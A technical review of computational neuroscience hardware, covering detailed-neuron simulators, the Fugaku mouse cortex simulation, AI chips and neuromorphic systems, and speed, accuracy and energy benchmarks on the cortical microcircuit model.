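NEURON, the most widely used simulator for detailed neurons, stores all the variables of one compartment or channel together. Its newer engine, CoreNEURON, stores the same variable for many compartments side by side, so a processor can load and update several values at once. *CoreNEURON* (2019) reports that existing models ran two to seven times faster than in NEURON and used between a seventh and a quarter of the memory.

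Arbor is a separate library designed to simulate detailed networks on modern supercomputers, using both processors and GPUs. Wybo and colleagues instead extended NEST, which already distributes neurons and spikes across a cluster automatically. With instructions that process up to eight compartments at a time, their code ran five to six times faster than NEURON and was also faster than CoreNEURON. The advantage was about the same on five reconstructed neurons from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to model cortical tissue in detail.

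GPUs can update all the channels in parallel, but the Hines method has to finish the outer compartments before the inner ones. If each neuron gets a single thread, that thread works through hundreds of compartments in turn. In *Fully implicit parallel simulation of single neurons*, Hines, Markram and Schürmann (2008) had already split single neurons across a dozen or so ordinary processors, with almost proportional speedup, by cutting the dendritic tree into pieces that each had at most two connections to other pieces.

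Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *A GPU-based computational framework that bridges neuron simulation and artificial intelligence*, divide the tree much more finely. A compartment is ready once all its outer neighbours are finished. In each round, the available threads process the ready compartments farthest from the cell body. In a small example with 15 compartments, four threads finish in 5 rounds instead of 14. For six realistic neuron types, 16 threads needed only 7 to 10 percent as many rounds as the serial method. More threads didn't reduce this further, because the compartments along each path from tip to cell body still have to be processed in order. The schedule doesn't change the equations, so the results are as accurate as the serial method's.

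With 16 threads per neuron, this solver was about 15 times faster than CoreNEURON's GPU solver. The gain for complete simulations was smaller, as the table shows:

| Simulator | Speedup | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| CoreNEURON | 2–7 | NEURON |
| NEST with compartments | 5–6 | NEURON |
| Zhang's group, one GPU | 8 | CoreNEURON on one GPU |
| Zhang's group, one GPU | 100 | NEURON on one processor core |

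The last figure, like GeNN's 200-fold speedup, is relative to a single processor core. The eightfold gain is more informative because both programs ran on a GPU.

Zhang's group used the extra speed to model a human neuron with about 25,000 spines, the tiny bulges that receive most excitatory synapses. Each spine needs two compartments, so the spines add about 50,000 to the model. Modellers usually avoid simulating spines individually by adjusting the membrane properties of the dendrite instead. The full model leaked more current and responded less linearly to clustered input than one with this shortcut. The group estimates that one A100 GPU could handle networks of up to 10,000 detailed neurons.

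### A mouse cortex on Fugaku

The largest demonstration so far ran on ordinary processors. In November 2025, Kuriyama, Akira and colleagues presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. It had 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses (about 2,900 per neuron). GeekWire reports that each neuron had hundreds of compartments and that a simulated second took at most 32 seconds to compute. According to Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, which supplied the biological data, even much smaller simulations at this level of detail often run thousands of times slower than real time.

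Feng and colleagues report that the run used 145,728 nodes. With 48 cores per node, each core had only 1.3 neurons on average. Adding nodes would therefore soon stop helping, unless the program split single neurons between cores.

Feng's group also cites an estimated arithmetic rate of 7.31 petaflops. If that rate and the 32 seconds come from the same run, each neuron took about 26 billion operations per simulated second, 18 times the estimate above. The higher figure probably includes work that the estimate leaves out, such as the synapse equations. Detailed neurons give the processors far more arithmetic to do, but 7.31 petaflops is still less than 2 percent of the 442 petaflops that Fugaku reaches in the standard supercomputer benchmark.

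The neurons are less detailed than the compartment count suggests. They have realistic dendrites, but *Specifications and Limitations*, the documentation for the Neulite simulation software, says the main ion channels are around the cell body and a simplified artificial axon replaces the real one. The public version of the software supports one type of synapse, places synapses at random positions that match the wiring rules, and accepts only constant currents as input. Arkhipov lists plasticity, neuromodulation and detailed sensory input as missing from the cortex model.

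The run tested speed and scaling, and it is much weaker evidence that the model behaves like a mouse's cortex. Arkhipov told GeekWire that a brain model can run on a supercomputer and still be incomplete or wrong. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* describes a smaller model that its builders tested more thoroughly against biology. That model has 4.2 million detailed neurons and 13.2 billion synapses, and it reproduced a range of laboratory experiments with a single set of parameters.

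Arkhipov also said that a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku. The simulation might be too slow to be useful, however. If computing time grew in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating one second would take about six hours.

### Detailed neurons on AI chips

Landsmeer and colleagues tested four AI chips by simulating the inferior olive, a region of the brainstem involved in movement and learning. Each model neuron had three compartments and 14 differential equations. Gap junctions, which are direct electrical contacts that carry current continuously, linked the neurons. Unlike a synapse with a delay, a gap junction requires the neighbour's voltage in every time step.

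All four chips ran the same program, written with the machine-learning library TensorFlow, though it was converted to another format for the GroqChip. In a network of 125,000 neurons, Google's TPU v3 was 1,208 times faster than the comparison processor, and Nvidia's A100 GPU was 28 times faster. The comparison processor had 16 cores, but one of the two versions of the program it ran used only one core for the connected network. If the speedups were measured against that version, perfect use of all 16 cores would reduce them to about 75 times for the TPU and 2 times for the GPU.

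The TPU was faster than the GPU because of the gap junctions between neurons. Without them, the GPU was about four times faster than the TPU. Adding an average of ten gap junctions per neuron slowed the GPU by a factor of 4.6 in small networks and 141 in a network of a million neurons, while the TPU hardly slowed down until the network exceeded about 100,000 neurons. A GPU program written specifically to exchange voltages between neurons might slow down less.

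The chips also differed in accuracy. The table gives the largest deviation from the processor's results when input made a small network spike, and the main difficulty each chip had:

| Chip | Largest voltage error | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Graphcore IPU | 0.087 mV | Much of the chip stayed idle |
| Nvidia A100 | 0.135 mV | Slow exchange between neurons |
| Google TPU v3 | 0.672 mV | Erratic running times in the largest networks |
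| GroqChip | 8.5 × 10³⁶ mV | No connected network above 729 neurons |

The GroqChip was the fastest in small networks, but its compiler turned the sparse connections into a dense matrix, which soon became too large as the network grew. The chip also calculates exponentials at reduced precision. The simulation became unstable when input made the neurons spike, even with time steps a hundred times shorter. In a test without spikes, the reduced-precision format that Nvidia's matrix units use was about as inaccurate as the GroqChip.

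The peak speeds quoted for AI chips come mainly from low-precision matrix units, but simulating a detailed neuron requires exponentials and additions at full precision. The chips that did well used their ordinary vector circuits. AI accelerators can still be fast, and a TPU simulated a mouse-sized inferior olive in real time, but their advantage over a conventional processor is smaller than their peak speeds suggest.

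Later work on GPUs includes *SimHH* (Engelen et al., 2025), which describes a simulator that spreads similar neurons with ion channels over several GPUs. The software behind the Fugaku run now also has a GPU version, which uses the scheduling method from Zhang's group. An abstract for CNS 2026, a computational neuroscience conference, reports that a desktop GPU ran 8,192 neurons 16 times faster than the processor version did on the same computer.

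### What neuromorphic chips can do

SpiNNaker's cores run ordinary programs, so they can simulate any neuron model, including those with detailed dendrites. Landsmeer's group is therefore too sweeping in dismissing neuromorphic chips for these models because their neuron equations are fixed in hardware. But SpiNNaker's cores are slow. Even at one operation per clock cycle, a 200 MHz core would run a single 300-compartment neuron seven times slower than real time.

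SpiNNaker2 suits the task better because it has floating-point arithmetic and a circuit for computing exponentials. Each chip has 152 cores running at 300 MHz and could simulate about 32 such neurons in real time, again assuming one operation per cycle. The 35,000 chips in Dresden would then simulate 1.1 million neurons, or only about 60,000 if each neuron needs as many operations as the Fugaku run implies. Their stated capacity of 5.3 billion is for much simpler neurons.

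Loihi represents dendrites more abstractly. On the first Loihi chip, users can group a core's 1,024 basic units into trees that form larger neurons. The units combine their signals by simple operations such as adding them or taking the largest. This can imitate a dendrite that responds only to certain combinations of inputs, but it does not solve the cable equation. Loihi 2's programmable neurons are more flexible, but because they use fixed-point arithmetic, they would have to approximate the exponentials in the channel equations.

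BrainScaleS-2 comes closest to the biology. Users can connect its neuron circuits through adjustable conductances, so that each circuit becomes one compartment and current flows between compartments as the cable equation describes. Schemmel's group designed the circuits to reproduce the spikes that travel back into the dendrites and the longer voltage plateaus that arise there. Because all the circuits run in parallel, a neuron with many compartments runs as fast as a simple one.

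The number of circuits is again the limit. Each chip has 512, so a 300-compartment neuron would take up most of a chip, and the mouse cortex would need 9 million chips. Smaller dendritic trees fit much better. A neuron with 3,880 inputs already needs 16 circuits for its synapses, so dividing it into up to 16 compartments would take no extra circuits if the synapses were spread evenly. The circuits offer only a few kinds of channel behaviour and need calibration, so they are better suited to studying what dendrites contribute to learning than to reproducing a particular neuron's measured channels.

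## Checking accuracy and comparing speed on one cortical circuit

The speeds reported so far come from many different models, so few are directly comparable. The main exception is the cortical microcircuit, which researchers have run at full size on ordinary processors, GPUs, FPGAs, SpiNNaker and IPUs. A fair comparison also requires checking that each machine simulated the circuit correctly, because a program that skips some of the work will run faster.

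### The circuit and why its size matters

Potjans and Diesmann published the model in 2014, using connection data from rats and cats. It has four layers, each with one population of excitatory and one of inhibitory neurons. Every pair of the eight populations has its own connection probability, which sets the number of synapses between them. The program picks the sending and receiving neurons at random, regardless of their position in the tissue. Weights and delays are also random. Most weights vary by about 10 percent around their mean, and delays average 1.5 ms for excitatory connections and 0.75 ms for inhibitory ones.

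About half of a real neuron's inputs come from outside this piece of tissue. The model replaces them with random background spikes or a constant current of the same average strength. The neurons then fire irregularly and mostly at different times from each other. Their firing rates differ between populations and resemble those in living cortex.

A cortical neuron has on the order of 10,000 synapses and connects to roughly a tenth of the neurons around it. A model needs about 100,000 neurons to reproduce both numbers, and the microcircuit is about the smallest model that can. A smaller model must use a higher connection probability or stronger synapses. *Simulating the Cortical Microcircuit Significantly Faster Than Real Time* (Heittmann, Psychou and colleagues, 2022) explains that such changes can preserve the average firing rates but not the correlations between neurons. Plasticity depends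 on those correlations, so a reduced model may give misleading results about learning.

Larger networks are less densely connected, so the microcircuit is a hard test for its size. It also needed only moderate hardware, and NEST has included a script for it since 2015. In 2014, simulating one second took several minutes, so neuroscientists had a practical reason to want faster machines.

### The checking procedure

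Two correct simulations soon produce different spikes, because the network is chaotic. A tiny rounding difference makes one neuron fire a step early, and the effect spreads to the rest. The check therefore compares statistics. Senk and colleagues recommend this procedure:

1. Start from the public reference version of the model, and state whether the background input is random spikes or a constant current. The constant current takes less computing.
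2. Draw each neuron's starting voltage from the range typical of its population. With the original starting values, over 4,000 neurons fired in the first time step, compared with about 25 per step later on.
3. Discard the first half second of activity.
4. To check accuracy, record the spikes for 15 minutes of biological time and compare them with data from a trusted simulator.
5. To measure speed, switch off recording and time at least 10 seconds of biological time. Very fast machines need a longer run for a reliable measurement.
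6. Repeat with at least ten random seeds and average the results.

The accuracy check compares how three quantities are distributed across the neurons of each population:

- **Firing rate** is the number of spikes divided by the time.
- **Irregularity** is the standard deviation of the intervals between a neuron's spikes, divided by their mean. Intervals of 100, 200 and 300 ms give 0.5. A neuron that fires like a clock scores 0, and one that fires completely at random scores about 1.
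- **Correlation** measures whether two neurons tend to fire together. The program counts each neuron's spikes in short bins, often 2 ms long, and computes the correlation coefficient of the two series.

Measuring the correlations requires the 15-minute run. Ten seconds contain 5,000 bins, and two unrelated neurons would show a chance correlation of about 1/√5,000, or 0.014. Fifteen minutes contain 450,000 bins, which reduces the chance correlation to 0.0015 and makes the model's own weak correlations detectable.

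A fast but inaccurate run would shift one or more of these distributions. For example, if a machine dropped inhibitory spikes, the receiving neurons would fire too often. If it used the same delay for every connection, many spikes would arrive together and the correlations would probably rise.

A difference between simulators is acceptable if it is no larger than the normal variation between random seeds. *neuroAIx-Framework* (Kauth, Stadtmann and colleagues, 2023) compared an FPGA cluster with ten NEST runs that used different seeds, and the three distributions matched closely. With identical wiring, the cluster produced 0.46 percent more spikes than NEST, while two random versions of the network on the same simulator could differ by more than 1 percent.

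That variation can mask small errors, so it is useful to count dropped or late spikes as well as compare the statistics. The reference data come from a simulator, so a match shows that the machine ran the model properly, not that the model behaves like a brain.

### Why the test misses individual weights

Senk and colleagues warn that the correlations stay the same if every weight is replaced by the average for its type of connection, a finding they attribute to a 2021 study by Dasbach and colleagues. This happens because a neuron's total input depends much more on how many inputs it receives than on differences in their weights. If neurons receive K random inputs on average, the number varies by about √K from neuron to neuron, so the total input varies by a fraction 1/√K. Weights that vary by 10 percent add a variation of only 0.1/√K, because most of their differences average out. For 3,880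 inputs, the two variations are 1.6 and 0.16 percent.

A simulator could therefore pass while storing only one weight per population and regenerating the connections from a seed, even though it couldn't run a model in which each synapse learns separately. Senk's group asks researchers to use simulators that can represent weights individually, or to state that theirs cannot.

The warning matters even more for whole brain emulation, because a copied brain would depend on its particular weights. A test that gives the same result without those weights can't show whether a machine has preserved them.

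### Real-time factors from 2018 to 2026

The table lists the main full-size runs. The figures up to 2023 come from the review by Senk and colleagues, and the later ones from Schöfmann and colleagues. BrainScaleS is missing because it has run only a reduced version.

| Year | Simulator | Hardware | Process node | Real-time factor | Background input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | NEST | 24 Intel Xeon processors | 22 nm | 2.47 | constant |
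| 2018 | SpiNNaker | 6 boards | 130 nm | 20 | constant |
| 2018 | GeNN | Tesla V100 | 12 nm | 1.84 | random |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker | 12 boards | 130 nm | 1.00 | both tested |
| 2021 | NEST GPU | RTX 2080 Ti | 12 nm | 1.06 | random |
| 2021 | GeNN | Titan RTX | 12 nm | 0.70 | random |
| 2021 | NEST | 4 AMD EPYC processors | 7 nm | 0.53 | constant |
| 2022 | CsNN | 305 FPGAs | 28 nm | 0.25 | random |
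| 2023 | NEST GPU | RTX 4090 | 5 nm | 0.39 | constant |
| 2023 | GeNN | RTX 4090 | 5 nm | 0.27 | random |
| 2023 | neuroAIx | 35 FPGAs | 28 nm | 0.05 | constant |
| 2024 | Custom design | 1 FPGA | 10 nm | 0.79 | random |
| 2026 | Schöfmann's group | 4 IPUs | 7 nm | 0.044 | constant |

The best result improved about 42-fold in eight years. The IPUs beat neuroAIx by only 11 percent, but they are programmable chips made for AI.

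Ordinary processors were faster than many people might expect. *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (Kurth, Senk and colleagues, 2021) reports a factor of 0.67 on a single server with two 64-core processors, and 0.53 on two servers. NEST stored every weight at double precision, so the same program could have simulated learning. Memory was the main constraint. When the group spread the work so that no two cores shared a cache, speed at first increased more than proportionally with the number of cores. The simulation slowed down abruptly at the 33rd core, the first that had to share a cache.

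The factor is an average over the whole run, so a machine with a factor of 1 or less can still be too slow on some steps to control a robot. Rhodes and colleagues distinguish this average speed from true real time, in which the machine finishes every 0.1 ms step within 0.1 ms. CsNN's slowest steps took 1.75 times as long as its average ones, still well under the 0.1 ms limit.

### CsNN: regenerated synapses and a central clock

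CsNN ran on the INC-3000, a machine with 432 FPGAs that IBM originally built for AI research. The FPGAs form a three-dimensional mesh, and each of the 305 that held the microcircuit simulated about 250 neurons. Storing the incoming synapses of 256 neurons would have taken 43 megabits, more than twice the on-chip memory of an FPGA. Heittmann's group therefore regenerated them from seeds. One time step runs as follows:

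1. A master FPGA in the middle of the mesh broadcasts a start message.
2. The other FPGAs update their neurons and send any spikes to the master, which broadcasts them to the whole machine.
3. For each spike, every FPGA looks up a seed and a number of synapses. Random number generators reproduce the targets, weights and delays, and the FPGA adds the weights to its input buffer.
4. Each FPGA reports to the master when it has finished updating its neurons and sending their spikes. Once all reports are in, the master sends the next start message.

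The start message follows the same route as the spikes, so it can't overtake them. An FPGA begins its next update only after it has processed every spike that arrived before the message.

The method reduced the network from over 2.5 GB to 348 MB. It reproduced the statistics of each part of the wiring, but not the individual synapses of the original NEST network.

An average step took 24.6 microseconds, and exchanging start messages and reports could alone take 18, so even with instant computation CsNN could not have run more than about 5.6 times faster than real time. Arithmetic had so little effect on speed that Heittmann and colleagues expected more complex point neurons to slow the machine by only about 7 percent.

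### neuroAIx: stored synapses and short routes

According to *Building on models*, *neuroAIx* began with neuroscientists who wanted to study long-term plasticity and test many parameters. Kauth and colleagues chose to store synapses in external memory because regenerating them would rule out learning and measured wiring. Their cluster has 35 FPGA boards, each with about 2,200 neurons.

The boards form a grid of seven by five, and cables link each board directly to all the others in its row and column. A step has four parts:

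1. Ten processing units on each board update up to 255 neurons each.
2. The board sends each spike to the ten boards it is linked to. Some of them forward it to the remaining boards, so it reaches the whole cluster in two hops.
3. Each board reads the sender's list of synapses and adds the weights to its input buffers. All lists have the same length, padded where necessary, so the board can calculate a list's address without looking it up.
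4. Linked boards tell each other that they have sent all their spikes. They do this twice per step, because a spike may need two hops, and then start the next step.

No master is involved, so a message never has to cross the cluster and come back. Boards also resend damaged packets. The machine can repeat a run with exactly the same spikes, which helps trace errors.

An average step takes 4.9 microseconds. When Kauth's group shrank the network to 77 neurons, a step still took 3.0 microseconds, so more than half of the time is fixed overhead, largely for synchronisation. The group considered memory modules with higher bandwidth but expected no benefit, because the delay before the first data arrive matters more.

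CsNN and neuroAIx both use 28 nm FPGAs, yet neuroAIx is five times faster with about a ninth as many chips. The comparison isn't exact, since CsNN also generated random background spikes, but CsNN spent most of its time sending messages through the mesh.

### Does a smaller process node explain the speed?

Senk's group argues that much of the progress comes from smaller transistors. Halving the width of a chip's features fits four times as many transistors into the same area. If power per area stays constant and the software can use all the extra circuits in parallel, the simulation runs four times faster. The real-time factor should then fall in proportion to the square of the process node.

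The GPU results fit this rule well. From GeNN's factor of 1.84 at 12 nm, the rule predicts 1.84 × (5/12)² = 0.32 at 5 nm, and the RTX 4090 reached 0.27. The rule fits ordinary processors less well. From NEST's 2018 result, it predicts 0.25 at 7 nm, but the measured factor was 0.53, on a sixth as many processors.

Specialized machines are much faster than the rule predicts for their age. The next table extends the line from the RTX 4090 to other process nodes and adds the number of chips:

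| System | Process node | Predicted factor | Measured factor | Times faster than predicted | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker, 2019 | 130 nm | 180 | 1.00 | 180 | over 300 |
| CsNN | 28 nm | 8.5 | 0.25 | 34 | 305 |
| neuroAIx | 28 nm | 8.5 | 0.05 | 170 | 35 |
| Single FPGA | 10 nm | 1.1 | 0.79 | 1.4 | 1 |
| IPU | 7 nm | 0.53 | 0.044 | 12 | 4 |

SpiNNaker and neuroAIx have almost the same lead, so a second line with the same slope runs through both. Senk and colleagues extend this line to smaller process nodes and conclude that a dedicated machine could plausibly run the microcircuit 100 times faster than real time. Based on the line, that machine would need a node of about 13 nm. GPUs and ordinary processors would need about 3 nm just to reach ten times real time.

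The IPU result falls between the two lines. At 7 nm, the line for dedicated machines predicts a speed of 320 times real time, which is 14 times faster than the IPUs ran. The IPUs ran 12 times faster than the line for conventional chips predicts. So a mass-produced AI accelerator can gain much of the advantage that Senk's group found in dedicated hardware, if its memory sits beside the cores.

The argument is weaker still because the rule assumes a fixed chip area, while the comparison is between one GPU and hundreds of SpiNNaker chips. SpiNNaker's 180-fold lead is smaller than its number of chips, and the single FPGA is hardly ahead. Dividing by the number of chips would be too harsh, though, because nobody has shown that a GPU simulation of this small network would speed up on hundreds of GPUs. The specialized machines' advantage may lie mostly in spreading a small network over many chips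 without communication cancelling the speedup.

Communication is also the weakest point of the extrapolation to 100 times real time. At that speed, a machine has 1 microsecond for each step. Synchronisation messages alone take about 2 microseconds in neuroAIx, and much of that is delay in the links between boards, which won't shrink with the square of the process node. Senk and colleagues also call a suitable communication architecture critical. Their projection implies about 35 times real time at 22 nm, the node SpiNNaker2 uses. SpiNNaker2 could test this directly, but its published measurements don't include the microcircuit.

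Senk's group lists the AMD processors' process node as 7 nm and Kauth's group lists it as 14 nm, and this difference changes the predicted speed by a factor of four.

### What the benchmark leaves out

Every run in the table used fixed weights. Senk's group expects simulations with plasticity to take longer. The ranking could also change, since CsNN, for instance, would have to store its changing weights in external memory.

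The timings also exclude building the network. CsNN needed up to 115 seconds to prepare it and 96 seconds to load it, but only 2.5 seconds to simulate ten seconds of activity. Senk and colleagues left out construction because they considered the software too immature for a meaningful comparison.

High speed on the microcircuit is weak evidence of high speed on larger models. Both FPGA systems send every spike to every board, so each new board adds traffic for all the others. Kauth's group expects this to prevent good scaling. The cluster can currently hold at most 89,600 neurons. Senk and colleagues suggest the macaque visual cortex model, which still runs far slower than real time, as a next benchmark.

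The microcircuit performs no task, receives no sensory signals and controls no body, so the test can't show whether a machine would reproduce an animal's behaviour. Other benchmarks, such as NeuroBench, measure how well a network performs a task. Senk's group expects the two kinds of test to converge once models include learning.

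## Measuring energy per synaptic event against the brain's twenty watts

The cortical microcircuit also lets researchers compare how much energy different machines need for the same work. The usual measure is the energy per synaptic event:

energy per synaptic event = energy used while the simulation runs ÷ (number of spikes × synapses per neuron)

Schöfmann and colleagues read the power of each of their four IPUs every tenth of a second while they simulated 15 minutes of biological time. The chips used 11,362 joules (J), and the network produced 222.6 million spikes:

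- 222.6 million spikes × 3,880 synapses = 864 billion synaptic events
- 11,362 J ÷ 864 billion = 13 nanojoules (nJ) per event

The run took about 40 seconds, so the four chips together drew about 290 watts. If a source gives only power and speed, the energy per synaptic event is the power multiplied by the real-time factor and divided by the number of synaptic events per simulated second.

### What the meter includes

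Senk and colleagues define energy per synaptic event using the power drawn at the wall socket during the simulation, including communication hardware but excluding the network construction phase. Many published figures cover less of the system. Chip-level figures leave out external memory, the host computer and power supply losses. Board-level figures usually include external memory but not the host. Even wall-socket figures normally leave out room cooling.

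The boundary can change the result several times over. Rhodes and colleagues measured their SpiNNaker system for 12 hours at a time in three states. It used 0.93 kilowatt-hours with all boards off, 4.93 with 12 boards idle and 6.59 with the microcircuit running. These readings support three different figures for the same run:

| What counts | Average power | Energy per event |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at the wall socket | 549 W | 601 nJ |
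| Without fans, network switch and power supplies | 472 W | 516 nJ |
| Only the increase over the idle machine | 138 W | 151 nJ |

The published figure is 601 nJ. It even includes idle chips, because the software allocated 12 boards to a model that needed only 6.6.

The range is even wider for Spikey, an early analog chip. *The effect of heterogeneity on decorrelation mechanisms in spiking neural networks* (2014) reports that the system used about 6 watts, and the chip under 0.6 watts, while Spikey delivered 700 million events per second. That comes to about 9 nJ per event for the system and at most 1 nJ for the chip. The paper estimates that synaptic transmission alone used a tenth of the chip's figure.

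Some researchers subtract idle power before calculating the energy per synaptic event. *Real-time cortical simulations* (Simula, Pastorelli and colleagues, 2018) reports 3.4 microjoules (µJ; 1 µJ is 1,000 nJ) per event on Intel processors and 1.1 µJ on ARM processors. The Intel servers drew 564 watts before the simulation started, and the run added only 92 watts. Including the idle power would raise the Intel figure about sevenfold, though some of it probably went to servers that the run didn't use.

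Papers on spiking networks for AI often estimate energy instead of measuring it, by counting additions and multiplying by 0.9 picojoules (pJ, or thousandths of a nanojoule), the energy of one addition on a 45 nm chip. Oh and Lee (2026) found in *SpikeBill* that 13 of 17 recent papers used this method or a close variant. They estimate by simulation that three of the published networks would need at least 10 to 26 times the reported energy on Loihi 2. For the microcircuit, the method would give 0.9 pJ per event, about 15,000 times less than the IPUs used.

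### From 10 microjoules to 13 nanojoules

The table shows how the published figures for the microcircuit have fallen.

| Year | System | Energy per event | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | NEST, 24 Intel processors | 9,900 nJ | Power meters in the server rack |
| 2018 | NEST, 6 Intel processors | 5,800 nJ | The same, plus the network switch |
| 2018 | SpiNNaker | 5,900 nJ | Wall socket |
| 2018 | GeNN, Tesla V100 | 470 nJ | Estimated from another workstation |
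| 2019 | SpiNNaker | 601 nJ | Wall socket |
| 2021 | NEST, 2 AMD processors | 330 nJ | Power meters in the server rack |
| 2023 | GeNN, RTX 4090 | 74 nJ | Whole workstation, estimated |
| 2023 | neuroAIx | 48 nJ | FPGA boards with external memory |
| 2024 | One FPGA | 9 to 21 nJ | Chip only |
| 2024 | BrainScaleS | under 12 nJ | Upper bound, reduced network |
| 2026 | Four IPUs | 13 nJ | Chips only |

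The review by Senk's group lists 4,400 nJ per synaptic event for SpiNNaker in 2018, but van Albada and colleagues, who made the measurement, report 5,900 nJ. The higher figure matches their data of 277 watts for 200 seconds, divided by about 9.4 billion events. Their best result for NEST was also 4,400 nJ before they added the network switch, which raised it to 5,800 nJ.

Between 2018 and 2023, energy use fell about 130-fold from the fastest NEST run to the GPU workstation. This comparison is reasonably fair because both figures cover whole computers. The IPUs' lead over neuroAIx is less certain because their figure, though 3.6 times lower, leaves out the host and other equipment, which would have to draw 750 watts to close the gap. The 9 nJ figure for the single FPGA is an estimate for its logic circuits alone, so the FPGA might not use less energy than the IPUs when measured at the wall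 socket.

The analog result is less impressive than it looks. At 162 billion events per second, 12 nJ per event corresponds to 1.9 kilowatts. That is an upper bound, but it applies only to the reduced network.

Much of the improvement comes from finishing sooner. Senk's group found that energy per event falls roughly in proportion to the real-time factor, as expected if machines draw similar power. GeNN's figures imply about 260 watts for the GPU workstation, close to what the four IPUs draw, but the IPUs finish in a sixth of the time. But speed doesn't always save energy. NEST ran almost twice as fast on 24 processors as on 6, but used 70 percent more energy. Rhodes and colleagues cite a small Jetson TX2 GPU that needed only 300 nJ per event, less than the V100, although it ran 25 times slower than real time.

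### SpiNNaker2 and Loihi 2

Neither chip has a published energy measurement for the microcircuit, but other measurements allow rough estimates. Scholze and colleagues measured 1.25 watts for a SpiNNaker2 chip with all its cores busy on a general processor benchmark. Dividing this by the chip's peak of 1.8 billion synaptic events per second gives 0.7 nJ per event. This estimate is optimistic because the peak comes from a synthetic test and the power measurement excludes the rest of the board.

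Such estimates can be much too low, as an earlier one for SpiNNaker was. Van Albada's group expected better software to fit the microcircuit onto half a board and reduce the energy to 30 nJ per event. When Rhodes's group simulated the microcircuit in real time a year later, the system needed 12 boards and used about 600 nJ per event, 20 times the prediction. Senk and colleagues expect SpiNNaker2 to be about ten times as efficient as SpiNNaker, which would mean roughly 60 nJ per event.

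Rosen and colleagues measured about 0.505 watts on Loihi 2 while simulating their roundworm model, regardless of its size. If each of the 12 chips that ran the fruit fly brain drew that much, together they would have used about 6 watts to deliver roughly 100 million events per second, or 60 nJ per event. At Hala Point's maximum power per chip, the figure would be 270 nJ. Both figures are estimates, as are the energies per event in *SpikeBill*, which Oh and Lee calibrated on a single published workload.

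### Where the energy goes

The addition takes almost none of the energy. By Oh and Lee's figures, an addition uses 0.9 pJ, while reading a weight from on-chip memory on Loihi 2 uses about 26 times as much, or 23 pJ. The IPUs use over 500 times that per event. The rest goes to finding the synapses, sending spikes between cores, updating neurons, running instructions and keeping the chips powered.

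Moving data between machines can use even more energy. Simula's group ran the same simulation of about 20,000 neurons on different numbers of cores. Eight cores in one server used 3,137 J above idle. Sixty-four cores in several servers used 16,082 J with a fast InfiniBand network and 36,798 J with ordinary Ethernet, and both runs took longer than the eight-core run. The messages were small, so the cores spent much of their time waiting.

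Chips also use energy when idle. Transistors leak current even when they aren't switching, and the clock signal that keeps the circuits in step uses energy in every cycle. At its higher voltage, a SpiNNaker2 core draws 8.1 milliwatts when busy, 3.6 when asleep and 0.4 when switched off. Oh and Lee report that static power, which a chip draws regardless of its workload, made up 58 to 88 percent of total power in measured Loihi 2 workloads.

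Event-driven chips save most when few neurons fire, but neuron updates and static power limit the savings. An early SpiNNaker test, cited by van Albada and colleagues, shows the effect. A board drawing just under 2 watts simulated 10,000 neurons in 1 ms steps and used 110 nJ per event in total. Each neuron update took 100 nJ and each event a further 43 nJ, so the power divides up roughly as follows:

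- 1.0 watt for 10 million neuron updates per second
- 0.8 watts for 18 million synaptic events per second
- 0.2 watts for everything else

If the neurons fired a tenth as often, the board's total power would fall by only a third, to about 1.3 watts, and the energy per event would rise from 110 to about 700 nJ. A quiet network can therefore look inefficient by this measure while using less energy overall.

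On Loihi 2, sparse activity saves energy mainly by shortening the run. In the roundworm test, the chip drew about half as much power as the small GPU computer, so most of its energy advantage came from its speed. A robot controller can't finish early, so it has to reduce power while it waits. *The SpiNNaker 2 Processing Element Architecture for Hybrid Digital Neuromorphic Computing* (2021) reports that adjusting voltage and clock speed to match network activity cut total power by 60 percent in a synfire chain, a network in which groups of neurons fire one after another.

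### The brain's energy per event

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, as Riaz, in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*, notes. With 100 trillion synapses and an average of one spike per second per neuron, that is:

20 W ÷ (100 trillion × 1 per second) = 200 femtojoules (fJ) per event

Van Albada and colleagues made a similar estimate for the cortex alone. They started from 0.3 watts per billion neurons in the whole brain and assumed that the cortex has a fifth of the neurons but uses half the energy, which gives 0.15 watts per 200 million cortical neurons. With 10,000 synapses per neuron, each synaptic event uses 19 femtojoules (fJ, or millionths of a nanojoule) at 4 spikes per second and about 760 fJ at 0.1 spikes per second.

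| Spikes per second per neuron | Whole brain, 20 W | Cortex alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,000 fJ | 760 fJ |
| 1 | 200 fJ | 75 fJ |
| 3 | 67 fJ | 25 fJ |
| 4 | 50 fJ | 19 fJ |

The cortex figures are lower because they assume 15 watts spread across 200 trillion synapses. The firing rate affects the figures much more, and it is uncertain. Electrodes outside the cells tend to miss neurons that rarely fire, so their recordings may overestimate the average rate. Recordings from individual cells suggested the rate of 0.1.

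The calculation also attributes all the brain's energy use to synaptic events, although neurons need energy to stay alive and maintain their resting voltage even when silent. Halving the firing rate therefore doubles the result without making any synapse less efficient. The result is an average, and an additional event would use less energy. The 20 watts also excludes the energy the heart and lungs use to supply the brain.

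The IPUs' 13 nJ is about 200,000 times the whole-brain figure at 3 spikes per second. This comparison understates the gap, because the chips' synapses only add a fixed weight, while a real synapse can also change its strength and take part in learning.

### A human-sized network in real time

Multiplying the energy per event by the number of events per second gives the power needed to simulate 100 trillion synapses in real time:

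| Basis | 1 spike per second | 3 spikes per second |
|---|---|---|
| IPU chips, 13 nJ | 1.3 MW | 3.9 MW |
| GPU workstation, 74 nJ | 7.4 MW | 22 MW |
| SpiNNaker in 2019, 601 nJ | 60 MW | 180 MW |
| NEST in 2018, 9,900 nJ | 990 MW | 3,000 MW |

These estimates leave out communication between machines. The column for 3 spikes per second is more reliable, because the microcircuit fires at about that rate. At one spike per second, the machines would still update every neuron and draw static power, so their consumption would fall by less than two-thirds.

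The IPU estimate is also uncertain because it depends on how much power the chips use while waiting. Storing the synapses would take about 1.3 million IPUs, and in real time each would deliver only about a twenty-fourth as many events per second as in the microcircuit test. If each still drew as much power as in that test, the total would be about 95 MW, so the true figure would lie between 3.9 and 95 MW.

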